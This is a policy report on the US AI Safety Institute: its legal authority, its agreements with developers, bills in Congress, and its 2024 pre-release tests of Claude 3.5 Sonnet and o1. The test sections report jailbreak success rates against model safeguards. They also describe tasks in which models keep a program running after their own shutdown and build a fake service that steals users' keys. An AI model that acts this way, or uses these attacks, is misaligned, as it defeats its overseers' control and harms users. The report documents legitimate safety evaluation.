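In May 2026 NIST wrote that evaluators from across the government could take part in the institute's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce, which by then had participants from more than ten agencies. It also wrote that the institute's agreements with companies supported testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. These statements are good evidence that the taskforce was active, but they don't show how much of its work involved classified information or whether a joint assessment ever changed a model.

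The memorandum also created an AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies. The memorandum listed the Energy Department and the NSA as members but not the Commerce Department, although it allowed some other agencies to join. The group dealt with the government's own use of AI in national security systems, so it was unlikely to settle questions about a company's unreleased model.

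### One model's path through the system

Suppose every agency had built what the memorandum asked for, and a company planned to release a new model on 15 August 2025. In early June, the company calls the institute, its primary point of contact. The company agrees to unclassified tests and supplies one version of the model with safeguards and one without. The institute tests both for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for autonomy, with help from members of the taskforce.

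The institute would also want the NSA and the Energy Department to examine the model. The company's agreement with the institute may not cover them, and the memorandum has no rule on whether one consent is enough for all three. The company could accept the Energy Department's tests for nuclear risks and refuse the NSA's tests.

If the company agrees, the testers still need somewhere to run the model. They can't send secret questions to the company's ordinary servers, where people without clearances could read them. The company will probably have to let the government copy the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, onto a classified computer. The Energy Department's "technical and legal tooling" was meant for this purpose. The NSA had no instruction to develop such tooling and would have to make its own arrangements or use the Energy Department's.

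If the NNSA had the model ready on 1 July, the Energy Department would have until 31 July to finish its evaluation and until 30 August to share the results with the institute. The company would have released the model two weeks before the second deadline. A conscientious agency would send an alarming result sooner, but the rules did not require it to, and they set no deadline for the NSA to finish its tests.

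The institute had to share feedback from its own tests with developers, but developers had no similar right to the results of classified tests. The institute's duty to pass on warnings covered only significant dangers. If the Energy Department found that a model gave modest help with one step of a weapons project, it had to include this in its assessment for the President, but no clause required anyone to tell the developer.

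A serious finding may also be too secret to explain to the company that built the model. If the institute could say only that the model had failed a test of nuclear risk, the company's engineers would have little idea what to fix. The memorandum did not require security clearances for any of the company's staff or an unclassified version of the finding.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a practical solution. After red-teaming the company's models in a secure environment for a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. Anthropic still called sharing information between a security agency and a private firm the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work. Such a list also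 helps a company catch dangerous conversations, but it doesn't show what dangerous information its model can produce.

The agencies might also disagree. If the institute found little cyber risk in the model and the NSA found a lot, the wording of 3.3(e)(iv) suggests that the NSA's finding would be enough to trigger a warning, because a determination by the institute "or another agency" counts. The institute would then have to deliver a warning it disagreed with, and the company could reasonably ask which tests to trust. The memorandum didn't give the national security adviser the job of settling such disputes, although the adviser would be the natural choice because that office received both the institute's results and the Energy Department's assessments.

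Some risks also fell under several agencies. Sabotage of a nuclear power plant, one of the topics in OpenAI's test questions, could involve the NSA if the attackers used software, the Energy Department because of the radioactive material, and CISA because the plant is critical infrastructure. Responsibility for radiological risk was also somewhat unclear, because the memorandum excluded only "nuclear risk" from the institute's unclassified tests. Read literally, it allowed both the institute and the Energy Department to test a model's knowledge of dirty bombs.

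Trump administration officials later quarrelled over who should test models. In June 2026, after a new executive order, some were upset with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

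## What legal authority did the institute have?

The institute had no legal power over AI companies. It could ask for a model, test it if the company agreed, and offer advice. Acts of Congress allowed NIST to do this kind of work but did not require it to test frontier models. The 2024 memorandum made the testing a duty of the Commerce Department, and companies supplied the models under agreements.

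### What Congress had authorised

Congress never passed a law creating the institute, which still had no formal authorization in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its powers were therefore those of NIST.

The most relevant statute is section 22A of the NIST Act, which Congress added through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. As codified, it gives NIST the mission to "advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines, and associated methods and techniques" for AI. NIST's director "may" support research on measuring AI systems' safety and resistance to attack, and on benchmarks and auditing methods. In 2022 Congress added testbeds (controlled settings for trying out systems) to the section, including ones for examining what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

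The section doesn't mention biological weapons or unreleased commercial models. But testing how well a model breaks into computers is easy to describe as measurement research, so the legal basis looks sound if the developer consents.

Because section 22A uses the word "may", a NIST director who ended the testing of frontier models would not violate it. A 2022 provision requires the director to continue supporting the development of AI and to carry out the activities of the 2020 act, but that duty is so general that the director could probably fulfil it through standards work alone.

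Section 22A also lets the director enter into contracts, including "cooperative research and development arrangements", on terms the director considers appropriate. The older Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act has detailed rules for formal cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research with a company, but not money. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that the company brings to the project, and it can withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. NIST used CRADAs for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group of companies, universities and other organisations that worked with the institute on guidelines and methods.

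All these arrangements require the other party's consent. Congress also specified that NIST's risk management framework for AI must be voluntary and must not require anyone to use particular technology products.

The statutes require NIST's director to keep two committees of Congress, House Science and Senate Commerce, "fully and currently informed" about all the agency's activities, a duty the memorandum left out. The memorandum's reports went only to the President and other officials, but the committees had their own legal right to hear about the testing. The statute does not require NIST to tell the public.

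Congress authorised spending under section 22A only through fiscal 2025, when the limit was $93.7 million for all the work the section covers. NIST's powers did not expire with that authorisation, because Congress can still provide money in its yearly spending laws. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

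### What the memorandum could add

The president needs a statute or a constitutional power to compel a private company, and section 3.3 of the memorandum relied on neither to obtain models. The section's main legal value was inside the government. The Secretary of Commerce can make an office in the department responsible for dealing with AI developers, but can't order the NSA to build a test or the Energy Department to share its results. Those agencies answer to different officials, so the instruction had to come from the president, and a later president could cancel it just as easily.

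### The agreements with companies

NIST's August 2024 announcement calls each of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic a "Memorandum of Understanding". Government bodies often use this form to record what both sides intend to do without creating a contract. The title alone doesn't determine whether an agreement is binding, since a court would look at whether the parties meant to make enforceable promises and what each gave in return. Some memoranda also contain binding clauses, especially on confidentiality. But Jackson describes these agreements as not legally binding, which fits the usual practice, and the announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model.

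Even a binding promise would have been difficult to enforce. If OpenAI had launched a model without giving the institute access, a lawsuit would have come too late to secure a pre-release test. The institute could have complained to the company or the White House, or refused to work with OpenAI again, but these options would have been unattractive to a new office that depended on companies' goodwill.

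The announcement doesn't explain how the agreements protected trade secrets, but general law protects them even without a special clause. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and employees convicted of it also lose their jobs. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company that gave the institute details of its training methods could therefore expect the government to keep them secret.

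The law is less clear about the testers' own findings. If the institute found that an unreleased model could write working attack software, the finding would be the government's, but it would reveal something about a product the company was still keeping secret. A CRADA has rules for such results, while under a memorandum of understanding more depends on the terms the two sides negotiated.

The terms were also easy to change. By May 2026 the center had renegotiated both 2024 agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.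 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements had covered only two developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### If a company refused

The institute could not require developers to share an unreleased model. If a developer refused, the institute could wait for the release and then test the model through ordinary customer access, or download it if the developer published the weights. But it would lose the chance to find problems before the public had the model.

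The institute could not delay or block a release, because developers were free to ignore its warnings. If a developer ignored a warning and the model later caused harm, the developer might face lawsuits, and the documented warning could count against it in court. This risk gave companies a reason to take the institute's advice seriously.

The institute did not need a developer's permission to publish its own results on a model that anyone could download. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions the center's later comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American models. Publishing details from a confidential test of an unreleased model would have been much riskier, because the Trade Secrets Act and any confidentiality terms in the agreement could both apply. A general statement that the institute had found a serious danger would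 probably not have revealed a trade secret, but a cautious agency would still have asked the company first.

The institute could not punish a developer for refusing a test. It issued no licences it could revoke, and NIST's AI statutes don't provide for fines. Other parts of the government had stronger powers, which they used against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST's statutes would not support either action, so the government must have relied on other powers.

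The Pentagon dispute was about weapons, and there is no public evidence that the government ever punished a company for refusing a test. But even if testing was voluntary in law, a company with large government contracts might reasonably worry that refusing would lose it goodwill elsewhere in the government, and so feel some pressure to agree.

### The compulsory reports that ended in 2025

Executive Order 14110 used compulsion only to get information. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of the models' weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than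 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them.

This duty was enforceable under the act, which punishes wilful refusal of a valid demand for information with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun using the act to obtain reports. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports.

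The institute could run its own tests only on models that companies chose to share. The government could compel companies to report test results, but the companies designed and ran those tests themselves. Mandatory reporting and the institute's testing would have worked better together, because the reports could have alerted the department to a powerful model from a developer that had no agreement with the institute.

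Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its regulation. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but didn't change the Defense Production Act. A later president could try to use the act for the same purpose, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers, but the government would still get only reports, not the models themselves.

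### What the revocations took away

The memorandum stayed in force after January 2025, even though the order that had called for it was revoked that month. Without the compulsory reports, the institute depended more on its agreements, because it no longer had a related source of information on companies that hadn't signed one. NIST's instruction to write red-teaming guidelines also ended, though it could continue that work under section 22A. The memorandum could presumably keep using the revoked order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the administration had rejected the policy behind it.

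The rescission on 5 June 2026 removed the rest of the presidential mandate. NSM-25 no longer required the Commerce Department to maintain a permanent testing capability or send the President a yearly report on safety assessments. More importantly, other agencies' duties also ended, including the requirement to share test results with the institute within 30 days. A classified directive or an agreement between agencies could impose a similar duty, but the public might not know about it.

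The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directs the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. This work may include joint testing. The officials listed for it do not include the Secretary of Commerce.

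The center remained the industry's primary contact because that role already had another basis, which NIST identified in May 2026 as the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A secretary can choose which office in the department companies should contact, but that decision does not oblige the NSA to work through that office. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before the rescission, set up a separate voluntary review with a large role for the NSA and ruled out mandatory licensing.

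NIST's powers under section 22A and its duty to keep Congress informed also survived. The agreements with companies survived too, since they rested on NIST's power to make such arrangements and on the companies' consent. They could continue without Biden's executive order, although the 2024 announcement presented the work as building on it.

The administration could still change the center's leadership and its place in the government without asking Congress, because no statute required the center to have its own director or to stay inside NIST. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a White House official cited by The Information, whose report is summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science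 office, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, according to the same report.

### Bills to establish the institute by law

Members of both parties began trying to establish the center in law while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, passed the Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but did not become law. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would have NIST develop red-teaming capabilities and would require safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber threats. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists supporters from industry and advocacy, including the Software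 & Information Industry Association and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The House bill that advanced furthest is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and set its place within NIST in law. The center would test models for national security risks, including nuclear ones, under voluntary agreements with developers. It could run both classified and unclassified tests, a wider role than the institute had under NSM-25.

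As introduced, the bill would also let the center publish its evaluations, but the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a finding based on both the center's own tests and a company's confidential data. The bill expressly denies the center any power to make or enforce regulations, and its provisions would expire after five years.

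The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, the figure in his earlier draft of a broader law, but withdrew the amendment because he thought it was too early to know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on specially hired technical experts, which was 15 in the bill as introduced. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, suggested in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center might need more than the proposed increases.

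By 17 September the bill had not reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. The table shows the last publicly known status of the main proposals, including two that would put duties directly on developers.

| Proposal | Main effect | Last known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
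| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Authorise the center's work on voluntary standards and benchmarks | Reintroduced on 26 February |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Establish the center by law with $100 million a year for 2027–2029, among many other provisions | Published as a draft on 4 June, then split into separate bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish the center by law and keep testing voluntary | Approved in committee on 25 June, with no publicly known floor vote |
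| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent reviews | Introduced on 23 July, with a co-author revising it in November |
| American AI Security Act | Require NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November and referred to committee |

There is no public evidence that Congress had passed any of these bills by the end of 2026. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, in this case on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. It also describes a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and a business group's proposal to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

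### A permanent office or a compulsory test

H.R. 9363 would establish the center in law but would not make its tests compulsory. Obernolte's main argument for the bill is continuity. MeriTalk reported that he told a hearing it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create another agency when the functions stayed much the same. Test designers and people with security clearances take time to find, and they may not want to join an office that could disappear after the next election. A statute would also give the center firmer confidentiality rules and special hiring powers.

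These benefits have limits. H.R. 9363 would not protect the director from dismissal, and Congress could authorise $20 million a year and then provide less. Kratsios supported putting the center into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. If Congress wrote that preference into a bill, the center could become permanent but do less testing.

The best argument for voluntary testing is that companies may share more with a tester that cannot regulate them. NIST says developers frequently gave the center models with reduced or no safeguards, but under a compulsory system a company's lawyers might tell it to supply only what the rules required. Voluntary agreements are also easier to revise as models change, while a legal definition of a dangerous model can quickly become outdated. Compulsory reviews could delay useful products, which would be especially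 hard to justify if the tests were unreliable.

The case for mandatory testing is strongest for developers that don't cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, its criteria cover too few models, or its reviews are too short. Every major American developer was taking part in May 2026, which reduced the first problem, but any of them could leave, and a new company might never join. Voluntary testing is least dependable when a company expects bad results or is racing a competitor to release a model.

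Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues for compulsory tests in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He says private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Under his American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would review the models. Developers would have to supply their models before release and generally follow the NSA's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so even a compulsory system would depend on having enough testers.

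## Which models did the institute test before release, and what did it find?

The institute published detailed results for two models that it tested jointly with the UK institute before release in late 2024: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By May 2026 the US institute, by then called CAISI, had reported more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not name the models when it announced that number. The two 2024 reports show in detail what the testers did with an unreleased model, but their scores are out of date because they measure what leading models could do in the autumn of 2024.

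### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgrade on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), on 19 November. They tested a pre-release version during "a limited period of access", but did not say how long it lasted. NIST had announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, so if access began after that, the testers had less than eight weeks before the release. They first did a trial run on practice tasks, fixed the faults they found in their prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. They kept the practice tasks separate from the scored ones because, as the UK AI Security Institute explains, testers who tune their methods on the tasks they later score can overestimate a model.

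Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, they also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The testers had tuned their software mainly for the Claude models, so a small lead over an OpenAI model is weak evidence that the new model is more capable.

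For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also taken. The model did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, for which it could write and run programs with standard biology software. It roughly matched them at reading tables from research papers, but was well below them at reading figures, planning the cloning of DNA and correcting laboratory protocols. The UK institute did not publish its findings on biology.

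The UK institute's hacking tests had 47 tasks, 32 of which experts had written privately. The model solved 90% of the 29 tasks rated suitable for a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge. It solved 36% of the 14 tasks at the "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience). Every model failed the three harder tasks.

UK staff then helped the model with some tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one task, it consistently found two of three weaknesses in the target but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. These trials give a better idea than the percentages of what a person working with the model might have achieved.

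The clearest warning came from the safeguard tests. When the US institute used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the model complied with most harmful requests in every category tested. The UK institute reused an attack it had tuned on the earlier Sonnet. On a public set of harmful questions, the upgraded model complied with 77.8% on the first try and 97.8% within five tries. The attack barely affected the model's score on a hard science test, so the attack had not made it less capable. A second attack, on a version that could use software tools, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

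The UK institute concluded that these safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. They tested only the safeguards built into the model, but a company can also take other measures against misuse.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again mention a limited period of access without giving its length. The version they received lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. That may be why they did not test safeguards this time, only hacking, biology, and software and AI development.

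The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers correctly. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full round of testing, so they made further changes and reran all the tests.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists more government participants than the Sonnet reports do. It says that experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The NSA and CISA staff read records of the models' attempts and commented on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. All four agencies belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce.

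The table gives the main scores from both reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models, which included the upgraded Sonnet in the o1 report.

| Test | Institute | Sonnet upgrade | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
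| Improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the three hacking rows, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The other rows show averages over all attempts. In the row on improving AI models, 0% is the score of the model the tester supplied and 100% is the best human result. The o1 report's opening summary gives o1 46% at the apprentice level, but its detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%.

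Overall, o1 performed about as well as the best models already on the market, but did better on cryptography challenges. In biology, it scored below the human experts in four of the five categories and about the same as them in the fifth, reading tables. It also matched the experts on cloning questions when the US institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

The institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that they offered no answer choices. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that the choices had helped the models. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA length of 379.

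Between the two reports, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 32.5% to 35% on the public hacking challenges and from 36% to 46% at the apprentice level, but fell from 57% to 49% at improving AI models. The December tests used the released version of the model, and the US institute had changed the number of attempts and the time limits for the test of improving AI models. A difference of several points between the two reports is therefore weak evidence that one model was better than another.

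### How one hacking task became part of a percentage

The 45% for o1 comes from Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. One of them, a cryptography puzzle called noisy-crc, took the first human team 36 minutes to solve during the competition, and o1 solved it only once.

The testers put the model in control of an isolated computer with common security tools. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, the software ran it and added the result to the record, and the cycle repeated. To succeed, the model had to find the hidden flag and submit it within 100 messages, with no partial credit.

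Each model had ten attempts at every task, which made 400 attempts per model. On noisy-crc, o1 found the flag in one attempt and failed in nine. The institute reported two measures:

- *Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, so noisy-crc contributes 10%.
- *Pass@10* is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts, so noisy-crc counts as fully solved.

By the second measure o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks:

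Pass@10 = 18 / 40 = 45%

Without its one success on noisy-crc, o1 would have scored 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. Its Pass@1 score was lower, with about 35% of attempts succeeding. Pass@10 is the better guide when an attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked and try again, and Pass@1 when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

The percentage is the share of these puzzles that o1 solved, not the chance that it could break into a particular company's network. Each puzzle counts equally, although the first human team to solve each one took anywhere from two minutes to almost 25 hours. o1 solved 18 of the 24 puzzles that a human team had solved within 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken longer.

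The institute also reported a standard error of 8 percentage points, which estimates how much the score might vary with a different selection of similar tasks. For tasks with only two outcomes, it follows from the score and the number of tasks:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

The gap of 10 points between o1 and the next best models is barely larger than this. But all the models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that any of the others solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them solved. It solved one of these puzzles in all ten attempts, which can't be luck, another in three, and noisy-crc in one. The results therefore support the claim that o1 was better at this kind of puzzle, but are much weaker evidence about hacking in general.

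### Why such a score is a lower bound

A success proves that the model can do the task with the tools it had, but a more patient or better equipped user might get better results from a model that failed all ten attempts. The institutes expected users to do so after release, because the public would have much longer than the testers to find good techniques.

Both institutes also spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. The limit of 100 messages probably held o1 back more than the others, because it was still solving challenges late in its attempts, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress. Cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 had lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point.

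Faults in the set-up can also lower a score. One UK test asked models to complete tasks with software tools that might be broken. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in only 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much less capable, and its known trouble with tools is a more plausible explanation. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

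But some features of the tests could make a model look more capable than it was. Cybench is public, so a model may have seen solutions during its training. The UK institute compared the Sonnet upgrade's results on public and private hacking tasks and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, though it had too few tasks to be sure of the reason. Multiple-choice questions let a model eliminate wrong answers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill at the real task than of skill at the test.

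For the same reason, a low score could not show that a model was safe. The institutes told readers in both reports not to take the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They did not estimate how likely an attack was or how much damage it might do.

### How much of the memorandum's list the tests covered

The two reports cover the capabilities listed in the memorandum fairly well, although the institute had finished testing the Sonnet upgrade before Biden signed the memorandum. The table lists the closest published tests for each capability.

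| Capability in the memorandum | Closest published tests | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding offensive cyber operations | 40 US and 47 UK hacking tasks | Deceiving people to gain access, attacks on critical infrastructure, most expert-level work |
| Speeding up biological or chemical weapons | US questions on laboratory biology | Knowledge of weapons, skill in chemistry |
| Malicious behaviour carried out autonomously | Hacking and software tasks without human help, harmful tasks for a Sonnet with tools | Whether a model would act this way without instructions |
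| Automating the creation of other dangerous models | Machine-learning engineering tasks | Building a model for a harmful purpose, putting it into use |
| Other risks the institute identified | Safeguards, for Sonnet only | The safeguards of o1 |

The institutes tested hacking most thoroughly, but nearly all the UK tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. The UK institute had no tasks at the level of a government's own hackers, a level it considered inherently hard to test with automated tasks. The institutes could use these tests to show that a model was not yet an expert, but they would have needed harder ones to measure the abilities of an expert model.

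The biology tests are the weakest match to the memorandum. The US institute asked about ordinary laboratory skills and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it wrote that it remained uncertain how the model's skills would translate into real risks, and it recommended laboratory uplift studies. Neither report includes a test of chemistry skills. The UK safeguard tests did use questions about chemical and biological weapons, but the graders checked whether the model gave relevant help, not whether its answers were accurate. The memorandum's wording was "biological and/or chemical weapons", so testing biology alone could have been enough to comply.

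Two of the UK's tasks for o1 came closest to autonomous malicious behaviour. In one, the model had to make sure a program would keep working after the model was shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. In the other, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's online service that would steal users' access keys. o1 managed this in three of ten attempts. The testers told the model what to do in both tasks, so the results show what it can do but not whether it would do so unprompted.

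The institutes tested models' ability to develop AI partly because of the indirect danger behind the memorandum's fourth item, that a model could help someone build a dangerous one. The US tasks measured a small part of the work involved, such as improving a program that identifies sea creatures in photographs. Building a dangerous model would require such skills, but also data, computing power and much else that the tasks did not involve.

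### Did the institute test two models in time?

The memorandum required the institute to pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025. Only OpenAI's o1 clearly counts toward that requirement. OpenAI released it six weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, and the institute had given the company its findings before the release.

The test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a doubtful example of testing under the memorandum because the institute finished it before the memorandum was signed. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, two days before the signing. (One passage of the technical report gives the release date as 10 October, but the model's identifier contains the later date.)

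It seems better to read the order strictly and not count the test. An order to do something within 180 days normally refers to work still to be done, and the institute already had agreements with two companies when it received the order. If an earlier test counted, the order would have required only one more. The argument for counting the test is that the order set a deadline but no earliest date, that the aim was presumably for the government to have examined two new models by the spring of 2025, and that the institute published its results after the signing.

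The institute also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model was already public. It ran the tests with the British and Singaporean institutes in October and November 2024, according to NIST's account of the pilot. The three institutes used standard public benchmarks, including one in 14 languages, to learn how to run tests jointly.

NIST's later count makes it likely that the institute tested another model before the deadline, but the announcement gives no dates. Either way, the institute met the order's literal requirement, since it only had to "pursue" the tests and plainly did so. The two published reports prove one test within the period, or two if the earlier Sonnet test counts.

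The order also covered who should receive the results. Both developers received the findings before release, and experts from other agencies saw some of the evidence on o1 directly. The national security adviser was also supposed to receive the results, but neither NIST summary mentions this.

### More than 40 evaluations by May 2026

At the end of 2024, both institutes planned to expand their tests. They also planned to spend longer examining models after release, when they would no longer have to finish before a company's launch date.

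NIST next gave a figure for the whole programme on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with three more companies. It wrote that the center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of leading models that were still unreleased. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two a month. That would be far more than the two joint reports suggest, and it is good evidence that the work continued after the change of administration.

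It is less clear what NIST counted. The sentence before the figure mentions evaluating models before release, "post-deployment assessment and other research", and "such evaluations" could refer to all of these. The number of models tested before release may therefore be well below 40. One model could also account for several evaluations if the center tested early and late versions or counted hacking and biology tests separately.

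The announcement doesn't list models, companies, dates or results. Outsiders can't tell from it how many evaluations took place before release, how long each one lasted, or whether the center still tested every subject it had covered in 2024. A two-day test and a two-month test would each add one to the total. Trade secrecy could explain some of these omissions, but less so once a model is on sale.

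The center also evaluated Chinese models after their release. For example, it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and a programming test of its own. NIST said its agreements with developers made the 40 evaluations possible, which suggests that the 40 don't include those of the Chinese models, but it did not say so directly.

### Did a test change a model or its release?

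The two joint tests provide no such case. The institutes gave their findings to both companies before release, early enough in principle for changes, but the institutes' summaries do not describe any response. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions that the two institutes tested a version of the model but does not give their results. The findings became public 13 days after the launch of o1 and four weeks after the launch of the Sonnet upgrade.

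The Sonnet safeguards would have been the most likely place for a visible change, because the testers had found a specific weakness there and a company can often do something about a known attack. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards before release, relied on measures outside the model, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, or decided that the model was not capable enough for the weakness to matter much. It is unclear from the institutes' published account which of these happened.

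The hacking and biology results gave neither company an obvious reason to delay release. Both models performed similarly to models that people could already use, and worse than human experts on most of the biology questions. A test that finds no large increase in danger can still be useful to a government, but it usually doesn't change the product.

NIST wrote in May 2026 that its agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", but gave no example. To confirm an improvement, an outsider would need the original finding, a description of what the company changed, and the result of a second test on the changed model. The 2024 reports contain only the original findings.

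## Did the institute deliver the guidance, benchmarks and reports it owed?

The institute delivered part of what it owed. It published a draft of the guidance for developers three months before the 22 April 2025 deadline, but no final version is publicly known. There is no public evidence that it completed the benchmark task, sent the President the report due in July 2025, or passed on a warning about a dangerous model.

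### Two drafts of the guidance

The institute began this guidance before Biden signed the memorandum. In July 2024 it released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered NIST AI 800-1. MeriTalk described it as a 27-page response to the 2023 executive order, which had allowed nine months for the work.

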